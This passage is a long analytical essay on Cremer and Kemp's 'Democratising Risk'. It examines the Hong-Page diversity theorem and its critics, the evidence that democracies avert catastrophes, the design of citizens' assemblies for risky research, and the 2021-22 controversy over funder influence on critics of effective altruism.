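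## The 2021 paper: the case for democratic decisions

In the last part of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that people's consent to surveillance and their safety should be considered together, whereas Bostrom treats them as separate questions. They argue that choosing which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour" because everyone has a stake in humanity's survival. They expect democratic decisions to be safer as well as fairer.

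Cremer and Kemp take their idea of democracy from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. She defines it as the rule of "the cognitively diverse many", meaning a large number of people who see and approach problems differently. These people have equal power, and they make decisions both by deliberating and by combining their preferences, for example in a majority vote. Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a matter of degree. An election after a campaign of slogans only partly meets the definition because it involves little deliberation. The same is true of a citizens' panel that advises a minister, because the panel has no power.

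In Landemore's account, discussion helps people notice what others have missed, and if they still disagree, a vote lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Nobody can know in advance whose perspective will help with a future problem, so she thinks the simplest way to get enough different perspectives is to include many people.

### Three arguments and two proposals

Cremer and Kemp first argue from fairness that anyone who excludes some people's views needs compelling reasons, because avoiding extinction and shaping the long-term future are projects that humanity shares. This argument would hold even if the public judged badly, but it applies to decisions more than to research. An astronomer who calculates an asteroid's path isn't making a decision for anyone else. However, if she persuades a government to divert it, and a failed attempt could drop it on another country, the people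 there have a claim to a say in the decision.

They also argue that a diverse group will judge better than a uniform one, and that voters will block extreme measures. They find it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation.

These arguments support two proposals that are easily confused. One is to bring people with different values and backgrounds into the field, build flatter institutions and avoid conflicts of interest. The other is to pass policy recommendations through citizens' assemblies and then wait for a larger body of citizens to approve them. As in the example of cooling the planet, diversity among researchers would not make a decision legitimate. An assembly could judge the recommendations of a very uniform field, but it would be choosing among options that the field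 had written.

The argument about better judgement mostly supports diversifying the researchers, while the arguments about fairness and extreme measures support letting citizens decide. So if the evidence on diverse groups turned out to be weak, the case for citizens' assemblies would lose only part of its support.

### Why a random team might beat the best one

The evidence on judgement comes mainly from a model by two social scientists, Hong and Page. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated teams looking for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each solver has a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver with the list (1, 11, 4) looks one place ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 11 places, then 4, and begins again. It stops when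 no step leads to a higher point. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers.

Hong and Page ranked the solvers by the average height at which they stopped, and compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Team members took turns, each starting where the last got stuck, until none could improve the result. In one published set of runs, the random team reached about 94.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team of the ten best reached about 92.6. In slides for a later talk, posted online by the American medical society AGOS (2021), Page described the random team as winning "by a substantial margin". The difference is about two points, or a quarter of the gap between the team of the ten best and a perfect score.

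The best solvers lose because they are alike and get stuck in the same places. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four points and three solvers:

| Starting point | Height | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | moves to B | stays | moves to B |
| B | 1/2 | stays | moves to C | stays |
| C | 3/4 | moves to D | stays | stays |
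| D | 1 | stays | stays | stays |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 12/16 and the others 11/16 each. Ten copies of solver 1 do no better than one, because they all stop at B. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from A or B to C, so they average 13/16. Romaniega is therefore mistaken in writing that no team could beat solver 1 in this example without including it. Two weaker solvers can beat the strongest one if each can continue where the other stops.

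Hong and Page also proved a theorem that Page called "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that all solvers agree on how good each point is, that no solver ever makes things worse, that every solver sometimes fails, and that some solver can improve on any point except the best one. It also assumes that one solver is the best on average and that there is an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Then, with probability one, there are team sizes at which a random team beats a team of the best individual solvers. In his slides, Page puts the main conditions more simply, saying that the solvers must all be "smart" and must approach the problem in different ways.

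### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In her example, there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, and number 1 is the best. Group A consists of the solvers picked by 50 rolls. It almost certainly includes all six, since 50 rolls miss a face less than once in a thousand attempts. Group B consists of the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls, which are all copies of number 1. By assumption, the six together always succeed and number 1 sometimes fails. Group A therefore wins, because it contains everybody, including the best solver. An employer choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants cannot use this result, because applicants are not identical copies of one another.

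Thompson also found an error in the theorem. Hong and Page had assumed only that somebody could always move to a different point, but that point might be no higher than the first. The theorem needs the extra assumption that no two points have the same height.

Thompson objected that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation's result. Hong and Page had measured the difference between two solvers by comparing their lists position by position. By that measure, her ten best solvers scored 120 for diversity out of a possible 135, and a random ten scored 131. She then built teams with the maximum diversity score, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

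The philosopher Daniel Singer replied that Hong and Page's measure of diversity was at fault. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position but contain the same three steps. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) reports his finding that most of the benefit comes from "coverage", the number of different steps a team has available. Thompson's own lists support him. Her ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, while her ten random solvers use 19. Three of the best solvers have the same three steps in different orders. So a kind of diversity does explain the result, but not the kind Hong and Page measured.

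This defends the simulation but not the theorem, and it does not show that the simulation resembles real problems. The ring's heights are random, so a solver that does well on one ring has no special advantage on the next, and "ability" means little more than past luck. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues made the landscape less random and found that the result was sensitive to the change, since real expertise can then carry over between problems. They advise against broad conclusions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and is more critical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Hankins and colleagues are more favourable. When they let solvers misunderstand one another, varied teams still tended to win, although the size of the benefit depended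 on how hard the problem was and how the team worked together.

### What survives for research on extinction

Hong and Page's model measures how good a solution a team finds, though Cremer and Kemp write that Hong and Page showed diverse groups to be more accurate. The model's solvers can always tell whether a new solution is better than the last, but a researcher who revises her estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 3% cannot tell whether the new estimate is better, and may never find out.

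A different formula applies to estimates, and Page has used it too:

(group's error)² = average of (each member's error)² − spread of the estimates

The group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, and the spread is the average squared distance from that figure. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and two researchers say 6% and 14%. Each is off by 4 points, but in opposite directions, so their average is right. If they say 14% and 22%, the spread is the same but their average is off by 8 points. Other perspectives therefore help most when they come from people whose mistakes differ from the group's usual ones. This is a good reason to want outsiders in a field where most people share a background. But choosing them well would require a record of past errors, which doesn't exist for extinction.

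Experiments on group decision-making have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, and that ability matters more in difficult technical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. Extinction research involves all three kinds of problem. Researchers estimate probabilities and work on technical questions, such as whether a virus could spread while remaining lethal, and nobody can demonstrate the right answers to most of the interesting questions.

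The model fits best when researchers are looking for dangers they have not yet thought of. They then want to consider as many possibilities as they can, and others can often check a suggestion once somebody has made it. An engineer may know that a vaccine factory depends on a single supplier of filters, which a virologist would not think to ask about. Avin and colleagues describe a version of this at CSER, where forecasting exercises on biotechnology and AI use varied experts and a "red team" to challenge the others.

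The model fits worst where people disagree about values. It assumes that all solvers rank the points in the same way, which Hankins and colleagues call considerably more restrictive than its other assumptions, since people with varied perspectives tend to disagree about what counts as a solution. A transhumanist and someone who hopes for a sustainable Earth, for example, would rank the points differently. Romaniega also notes that, with a large enough random team, the theorem's assumptions guarantee that everyone agrees on the right answer, so they would never need to vote. This makes it a poor model of politics, and of Landemore's democracy in particular, where people vote because discussion has not settled the matter.

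In Hong and Page's model, "diversity" means differences in how people encode problems and look for solutions, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, according to The University Record's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. Life experience may lead to such differences, but the model does not show this. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes this kind of variety from representative diversity, in which a group resembles the population. If 90% of a population thinks alike, a representative assembly will be less varied than a panel chosen for its disagreements. Cremer and Kemp want variety among researchers and representation among the citizens who decide, and a single theorem cannot justify both.

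### Whether voters prevent catastrophes

Cremer and Kemp call the third ground a fail-safe mechanism and say it seems to work even in the "deeply imperfect" democracies we have. Their evidence is uneven, and it concerns elected governments rather than the assemblies they propose.

Cremer and Kemp's claim about famine goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists would report the hunger and voters would punish the government. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that democracies do not prevent malnutrition. The political scientist Olivier Rubin and others dispute the claim about famine itself, pointing to food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. These were far smaller than China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions under a dictatorship.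 The evidence supports a weaker claim, that democracies are much less likely to let a famine grow that large.

On war, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2013 article in which Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett defend the "democratic peace" against statistical criticism. The finding that democracies rarely fight one another is well supported. Whether they fight less overall is much more disputed, since they have often gone to war with dictatorships and colonial subjects. A world made up only of democracies might be more peaceful, but adding one more democracy to today's world would not necessarily reduce war.

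The claim about women's suffrage comes from *The Suffragist Peace*, a 2020 article by Joslyn Barnhart, Dafoe and two colleagues. They combined data on conflicts between states with survey experiments in which women were, on average, less willing than men to use force. They argue that women's votes help to explain why democracies keep the peace. That effect is harder to establish than the difference in attitudes, because many countries extended the vote around the two world wars, when much else was changing. The evidence also concerns adding cautious voters, which is different from adding diverse ones.

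The evidence on nuclear weapons is the most contested. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys showing little public support for using them. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60% approved of the strike, even when told it would kill two million civilians. People who oppose nuclear weapons in general surveys may abandon that principle when their own soldiers are in danger.

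Climate assemblies show that citizens will support strong measures. In France, 150 people chosen by lot met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals, including a referendum on making ecocide a crime. But the government had asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030, so the goal was already fixed. The government also weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and at their last meeting the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

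One of Cremer and Kemp's points could count against them. They mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and take these as a sign that voters do not ignore danger. But these technologies may reduce risk by replacing coal or protecting harvests, so a cautious electorate can block protective measures as well as reckless ones. Its representatives can also approve emergency powers, as the US Senate did when it passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1.

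Cremer and Kemp suggest that the fail-safe may simply be collective self-interest, since voters will not tolerate policies that could kill a sizeable part of the electorate. This fits the evidence better than the idea that democracies are prudent in general, because famine kills voters, whereas the victims in Sagan and Valentino's scenario were foreigners. If the fail-safe is self-interest, the people in danger must have a vote, and a global catastrophe endangers nearly everybody.

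### Public opinion on AI

Cremer and Kemp's polls were about nuclear weapons and climate change. By 2025 pollsters were regularly asking about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

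Two of these sponsors campaign for restrictions and chose their own questions, so their results call for some caution. The Gallup result is the most useful, because its question includes a downside and it comes from a polling company. None of the polls shows how people would vote after hearing a month of evidence, or how much they would give up. Like the surveys of moral views, they cover a few rich countries, while the systems will affect people everywhere.

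Deliberation on AI is rarer. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over several weekends to discuss AI in the European Union. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Unlike a poll, both let people learn before they answered. But a government or a group of companies chose the subject and kept the power to decide, and neither exercise asked participants whether anybody should build superintelligence.

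### People who cannot vote

Future generations have the most to lose from extinction and cannot take part in an assembly. Commenting on Cremer and Kemp's forum announcement of the paper, Rubi complained that it never mentions how difficult it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a serious omission, because the usual argument for longtermism is that existing institutions neglect these people.

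Voters can be short-sighted about their own lives too. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Voters who will not reward protection against floods that come every few years may not reward protection against a pandemic that comes once a century.

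Some of the best answers come from longtermists themselves. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made four main proposals:

- Research institutes inside government would study long-term effects.
- Posterity impact assessments would require lawmakers to state how a bill is likely to affect future people.
- Futures assemblies, chosen by lot like a citizens' assembly, would have the task of representing future generations.
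- A legislative house devoted to future generations would share in making law.

MacAskill had also suggested giving younger people's votes more weight, because they will live with the results for longer. In his illustration, the vote of someone aged 18 to 27 has six times the weight of the vote of someone aged 68 or over. The proposal breaks Landemore's rule of equal power. It also assumes that young people vote with the distant future in mind, though they may be thinking of their own next ten years.

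The futures assembly is close to what Cremer and Kemp want. Both proposals would choose ordinary people by lot and let them hear from experts. But members of a futures assembly have to speak for future people, who can never object that the members got it wrong.

There is some evidence that such a mandate changes behaviour. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the future*, had small groups in a laboratory choose between more money for themselves and more for the groups that followed. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise. The result is encouraging, but the sums were small and the later groups would soon take part, so it doesn't show that anyone can speak for people a thousand years away.

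Governments have been reluctant to give such bodies power. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 but let the post lapse after one term. Hungary created an independent ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy position a few years later. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot overturn them. A house with a veto would be a much bigger change, and it would need the votes of the politicians who would lose power to it.

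Cremer and Kemp could also reply that present voters already have strong reasons to prevent extinction, because it would kill them. This is a good answer for the next few decades, but it does not cover slow dangers that would fully develop after today's voters are dead, or the risk that today's voters use up options their descendants would have wanted.

### Who would convene an assembly, and what it could hear

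Nobody has the authority to call an assembly for the world. The United Nations answers to governments, many of which are not democratic, and a foundation that paid for an assembly would face the same questions about influence as the field does now. The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which a group of civil-society organisations set up before the Glasgow climate summit. A lottery weighted by population picked places around the world, local organisations recruited people there, and 100 of them deliberated online through interpreters. The Global Assembly showed that a small global sample is practicable, but it did not bind any government, and most of the people it represented had never heard of it.

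Some hazards are also unsafe to discuss openly. In the same forum thread, where others warned against suppressing ideas, a commenter gave the example of information about which ways of making "omnicidal bioweapons" are likely to succeed. If an assembly needed such details to reach a decision, discussing them openly would spread the knowledge it was trying to contain.

Citizens usually would not need secret facts. For example, they can decide how much risk a laboratory may impose on its neighbours without knowing which mutations make a virus spread. If they do need secret facts, they could meet in private under a duty of confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do and as the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services usually does. Outsiders could then no longer check their reasoning. Experts also decide which facts are too dangerous to share, so they could keep awkward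 questions from the public by calling them hazardous. One remedy is to have a second group of specialists, with no stake in the research, check every request for secrecy.

Secrecy affects expert decisions in the same way. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments, including Fouchier's, that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later it supported publishing revised versions of the papers. The people an escaped virus might infect had no part in either decision.

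### An assembly on dangerous virus research

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once did something like what Cremer and Kemp propose. In July 1976, after scientists had held their own meeting at Asilomar, the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier gene-splicing experiments at Harvard and MIT. The city then appointed a board of local residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for several months. Early in 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards stricter than the national ones, and the council agreed. Officials had picked the members, so the board was not a random sample, but people without a background in molecular biology had understood the dispute well enough to propose their own conditions.

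Suppose a government asks 100 adults, chosen by lot, whether to pause experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily. Supporters of the research estimate one chance in 1,000 each year that a virus escapes and starts a pandemic that kills ten million people. Over ten years that is a chance of about 1%, or 100,000 deaths in expectation. They also estimate a 20% chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic within the decade, and think their findings would cut its deaths by 5%. This would save 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 million = 100,000 lives in expectation, so on these figures the research would save about as many people as it killed. It would clearly be worthwhile if an escape were ten times less likely, but if an escape were ten times more likely, it would kill about ten times as many people as it saved.

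The assembly can decide what should happen while the experts disagree, though its vote cannot settle which figure is right. Published estimates of this kind of risk have differed by a factor of more than ten million. The assembly's members might hold that whoever creates a danger has to show that it is small, or that a death from a laboratory accident is worse than one from a natural outbreak because somebody chose to run the risk. They might care that the laboratory's neighbours bear more of the danger than the people who would buy the vaccine. Neither virologists nor philosophers have special authority on these questions.

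Suppose 64 members vote for a three-year pause that exempts routine vaccine production, and ask for an independent estimate of the accident rate before anyone lifts it. Under Cremer and Kemp's scheme, a wider group of citizens must then approve the recommendation. Ireland offers a model. Its assembly on abortion recommended a change to the constitution in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters approved it in a 2018 referendum. For a research pause, a vote in an elected parliament would probably be enough, since the pause is temporary and doesn't change the constitution.

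The assembly's authority would have limits. It could not punish a researcher for an experiment that was legal at the time, and a court could still strike down a law that breached basic rights. If a new flu started spreading, the government might have to suspend the pause before the assembly could meet again. The law should then require the government to report back by a fixed date. The pause would not apply abroad, so the experiments could move to other countries. The government could refuse to fund its own scientists' work there, but it would need a treaty to do more.

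The border matters even more if the vote goes the other way. If 64 members had voted to let the experiments continue, an escaped virus could have killed people in countries that had no part in the decision. A national assembly has a fair claim to stop its own laboratories from endangering others, but a much weaker claim to accept the danger on their behalf. The same is true of future people. A three-year pause leaves them nearly all their choices, but they would have to live with the effects of an escaped virus, or might never be born.

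## The dispute over publication and funders, 2021 to 2022

Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, and Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in a post called *Democratising Risk - or how EA deals with critics*. The paper is about who should decide which risks humanity takes. Much of her post addressed the narrower question of whether researchers who depend on a few donors can safely say in public that those donors' favourite ideas are wrong.

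### What Cremer alleged

Cremer wrote that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had sought out about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She praised the many effective altruists who had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it, but said others had accused her and Kemp of poor scholarship and bad intentions. She and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish.

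Cremer's most serious charge was that some people, often senior scholars in the field, had tried to stop publication. She said they mostly feared that the paper would offend important funders. By her account, they told the authors in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some of them had also said that the field already welcomed criticism. She named nobody and added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

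The post alleges that colleagues were afraid and tried to talk the authors out of publishing, but not that any funder threatened them. Some later readers missed this difference. In late 2022 *The Economist* reported that Cremer and Kemp had heard that they and their institutions might lose funding, and a forum user discussing the article admitted to having taken this for a threat from the funders. Cremer's essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) keeps to the original claim that some effective altruists urged the authors not to publish because they feared for their institutions.

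Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly that person identified with effective altruism. This is an impression from about 20 people, half of whom she and her co-author, Kemp, had chosen for their scepticism. The reviewers closest to the movement probably also knew the criticised literature best, so they may have objected because they had found mistakes. Her report of why people opposed publication is better evidence, because they told her their reasons and she was describing the paper's history on behalf of Kemp as well as herself.

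### The money behind the field

The fear makes sense only if the field depends on a few funders. Cremer and Kemp give figures in a footnote, which they call an indication of where the field's resources come from and not a full account:

| Funder | Recipient or area | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency billionaire | The institute's AI safety programme | $25 million in total, with his support |
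| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Over $14 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Global catastrophic risks | Over $37 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Potential risks from AI | $196 million |

Cremer and Kemp calculated the last three totals from Open Philanthropy's online database on 1 December 2021, and the footnote cites no source for the other amounts. The three add up to $332 million. These totals probably include the grants to Oxford and Georgetown, so adding up the whole column could count those grants twice. The money also funded work well beyond existential risk. Cremer and Kemp say this about the AI grants, and it must also be true of much of the pandemic work.

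The figures in the footnote show that a single funder was very large, but not what share of the field's income it supplied, because they leave out universities, research councils and other foundations. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, helped to pay for CSER's first big research programme. The figures therefore cannot show whether a centre got a third of its budget from one donor or nearly all of it, which are very different positions to be in.

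In the 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp write that the field's billionaires and millionaires often hold advisory positions as well as financial power. At CSER, for example, Tallinn was a co-founder and Musk sat on the advisory board. They also think that techno-utopian ideas closely resemble what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the "Californian Ideology" in 1995, a mixture of technological determinism and free-market economics that grew up in Silicon Valley. They name Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as a funder who strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach, so a colleague worried about offending Open Philanthropy could point to a specific passage.

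Donors who share an outlook can narrow a field even when nobody in it is afraid to dissent. If a donor who expects a digital civilisation in space funds ten people who expect it too, none of the ten has to hide anything. Ten years later, an outsider would see the same agreement as in a field where dissenters were afraid to speak. Frightened dissenters need protection, but a field whose members sincerely agree needs people with other views, and probably other donors.

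By October 2022 the question had reached British party politics. The journal *Renewal* had drawn on Cremer and Kemp's work in writing about Labour for the Long Term, a group that wanted the Labour Party to adopt policies against long-term risks. Jones and Klemperer (2022) then interviewed Kemp for the journal, introducing him and Cremer as researchers close to effective altruism who had spoken publicly about its "worrying reliance on billionaires".

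### What the funders answered

Several people who made or advised on grants replied to Cremer's post on the forum. MacAskill said he was sorry that people had discouraged the authors and that the authors had worried about funding. He wanted to support serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and he invited anyone who needed money for such work to write to him. Nick Beckstead, who had managed grants on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. He also rejected the idea that publishing such criticism was dangerous. Another commenter agreed and saw nothing in the paper harmful enough that the authors should have considered withholding it.

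These replies mattered because of who wrote them. MacAskill's next book, *What We Owe the Future*, is on the paper's list of texts that share the techno-utopian approach, so he was defending the publication of criticism aimed partly at himself. Beckstead had just moved to the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. About two months later he was leading its Future Fund, which MacAskill advised and which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022.

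In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, then held a contest for critical work with a prize fund of $100,000. The largest prizes went to essays about a charity evaluator's cost-effectiveness model and a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. These were substantial pieces, but they helped effective altruists do better what they were already doing. Cremer had argued in a 2020 essay that the movement welcomes small disagreements and penalises deep ones. The result fits her argument but doesn't establish a penalty, because the judges may simply have found the technical entries better. Cremer had also discussed structural reforms with MacAskill, which the next section covers.

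Commenters on the announcement also attacked the paper itself, chiefly for covering too much and ignoring counterarguments. Both complaints have some merit. The paper goes from population ethics to emergency powers in 28 pages, and specialists could fairly find their own subject treated thinly. One of the authors' defenders later complained that people had called the paper both too broad and too narrow, and both too harsh and not direct enough, as if any objection would do. But these contradictions are weak evidence of bad faith, because more than 20 reviewers could hardly have all agreed.

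Cremer did not say who had opposed publication, and some commenters used pseudonyms, so people guessed at their identities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of CSER's leaders, was suspected of writing the comments posted under the name Rubi. He replied under his own name that he was not Rubi, that he had seen an earlier draft but not the published paper, and that he would stay out of the discussion. His reply did not indicate what he thought of publication. In a later thread, a commenter assumed that a pseudonymous critic was Cremer. She denied it, and he apologised after the moderators intervened. Both cases suggest that anonymity offers little protection in a small community.

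### Torres and the early drafts

Forum readers did not know in December 2021 that Emile Torres had worked on early drafts of the paper. By then Torres was one of longtermism's most hostile critics and had published long attacks on it that year in the magazines *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. The published paper cites Torres as a critic of the field and as Beard's co-author. Its acknowledgements thank "almost two dozen reviewers" without naming them, and do not mention Torres's work on the drafts.

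When Torres's involvement became known, some effective altruists alleged that the authors had concealed it. Cremer had asked readers to judge reviewers by their reactions to a draft. The critics argued that if Torres had helped to write that draft, a suspicious reaction was easier to understand, because many reviewers believed that Torres had misrepresented them or their colleagues. In that case, they said, even the question "Do you hate longtermism?" would sound less paranoid. They added that people who had left out such an important fact might have left out others.

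Other commenters replied that the pressure was equally wrong whether or not Torres was involved in the paper. One thought that hiding Torres's part was deceptive but did not change the rest of the story. If outsiders had pressed the authors to alter the list of names, this commenter added, that was another example of the problem. The discussion did not establish that anyone had done so.

A paper can lose an author for ordinary reasons, such as when collaborators fall out or when a text changes so much over 28 versions that little of one person's writing is left. Medical journals ask authors to acknowledge contributors who don't qualify as authors. By that standard the paper should have thanked Torres, if Torres agreed, but philosophy has no such formal rule. Leaving Torres out of the forum post is harder to excuse, because the post was about how people had received the drafts, so who wrote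 them was relevant.

The disclosure weakens Cremer's claims about accusations of bad intentions, and perhaps about some of the broken friendships, by giving a second explanation for them. It matters less for the warnings about money. A senior scholar who thinks that one paper could cost an institute its funding believes the institute depends on its funders, whoever wrote the paper. But the scholar's fear may have been narrower than Cremer suggested. Colleagues may have expected funders to tolerate criticism from two insiders but resent a collaboration with someone they regarded as an enemy. Neither side has published the information needed to decide between these readings, namely which reviewers saw which version and whether those who raised the funding worry knew about Torres.

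### How money can silence critics without a threat

A "chilling effect" occurs when people hold back something they are free to say because they fear the consequences, and it can happen without a threat or a plan. By Cremer's account, the people who tried to stop her and Kemp were other researchers. Simple arithmetic shows why colleagues might do this even if the funder would never have retaliated.

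A hypothetical research centre has a budget of £2 million a year, with £1.2 million (60%) coming from one foundation. Two of its 20 researchers write a paper criticising the foundation's ideas. The director thinks there is a 5% chance that the foundation will withdraw, which makes the expected loss £60,000 a year, roughly the cost of one junior researcher. All 20 researchers would share that loss, although the two who wrote the paper would get most of the credit. The director can therefore think the paper worthwhile, trust the foundation almost completely and still ask them to drop it.

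If ten foundations each provide £120,000 and each has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing, the expected loss is still £60,000. The chance that at least one withdraws rises to about 40%, but the centre can survive the loss of one. The chance of losing all ten at once falls from one in 20 to about one in ten trillion. This protection depends on the foundations deciding independently. If they take advice from the same few people, they may all withdraw together, and the risk of losing all the funding could again be close to one in 20. Cremer's 2020 essay had described a movement with that kind of overlap.

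Evidence from elsewhere suggests that researchers censor themselves even when their funder stands by them. In 2003 conservative politicians and campaigners in the United States attacked a list of grants from the National Institutes of Health, many for research on sexual behaviour. The agency reviewed and defended the grants. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed the researchers on the list for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), and about half of the 82 who replied said that they now removed potentially controversial words from the titles and abstracts of their applications. The parallel is not exact, since these researchers had faced a public attack.

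The philosopher Alice Crary makes a similar claim about animal advocacy in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*. Charity evaluators guided by effective altruism decide which organisations count as effective, and so which ones receive money. Crary writes that advocates have objected to this, but often quietly, because they fear alienating funders. Her account is useful because it reports the same complaint from a different cause, but like Cremer's, it requires outsiders to take somebody's word for what people did not say.

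The replies from MacAskill and Beckstead probably reduced critics' fear of retaliation. A public promise makes retaliation more embarrassing, because a rejected critic can quote it. But it binds only the person who makes it, not the advisers who assess applications or whoever later takes over the job. It also does not cover smaller losses that are not funding decisions, such as a missing invitation or a lukewarm reference.

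A critic who does apply and fails will not learn much from the rejection. If a fund turns down 80% of applications from ordinary researchers and 85% of equally good ones from known critics, then of every 100 critics who apply, 85 fail, five of them because of their views. Each rejected critic would be about 94% likely to have failed anyway, and she could not tell whether she was one of the five. The grant-makers might not know either, since a slight distaste for an argument can feel like a judgement about its quality.

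### Telling weak work from unwelcome work

Commenters raised this last problem in the discussion of Cremer's post. A reviewer who advises against publication, or a funder who declines to pay for more work, may think the work is bad. Some critics of any field are wrong, and a foundation that supported every critic would waste its money. If a funder had refused Cremer and Kemp a grant and cited the paper's weaknesses, an outsider could not have told from that alone whether the funder was punishing them.

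Research funding depends on judgements of quality, and an expert's judgement depends partly on what she already believes. The psychologist Michael Mahoney demonstrated this in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). He sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers rated the method more highly when the results supported their own theoretical outlook. They were probably not being dishonest, because someone confident in a theory has reason to suspect a mistake when an experiment contradicts it.

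The main limit of the funders' assurances is that Beckstead could keep his promise never to hold criticism against anybody and still turn down critics because he found their arguments poor. A grant-maker who finds the case for strong longtermism convincing will tend to think that a paper against it has missed something, and may be right. But if nearly all the grant-makers in a field share that conviction, their honest judgements will tend to go against critics, who will have nowhere to appeal.

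Cremer answered the charge of low quality by saying that reviewers had applied a double standard, demanding far more evidence for the claims about democracy in *Democratising Risk* than the field had demanded for differential technological development. That is the right kind of comparison, and the published papers lend her answer some support, since *Democratising Risk* and Bostrom's much-cited 2013 paper both contain mistakes. The comparison is not decisive, because nobody knows what Bostrom's reviewers said before publication.

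The reasons Cremer reports also matter, because a colleague who objects that a paper will lose them funding is not judging its quality, as one who calls its argument weak is. Many people may have meant both, since it is natural to think that a good paper would be worth the risk and a flawed one would not. Fear of losing funding would then still have raised the standard that a critical paper had to meet.

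### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence is the reviewers' comments in emails and shared documents, which the authors could publish without names and with the reviewers' permission. Readers could then see how many people mentioned funding, whether they did so as advice or as pressure, and what they said about the arguments. For now, the public has only the authors' summary of a long series of private conversations.

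Grant records would be of limited help. Open Philanthropy published the grants it made, as Cremer and Kemp's footnote shows, but not the applications it refused. Even complete records would probably contain too few critics to reveal a difference in rejection rates. Detecting the gap in the example above, between 80% and 85%, would take about 900 applications from each group. If a fund rejected 95% of critics, about 70 from each group would be enough, but the field may not have had that many critics applying for money.

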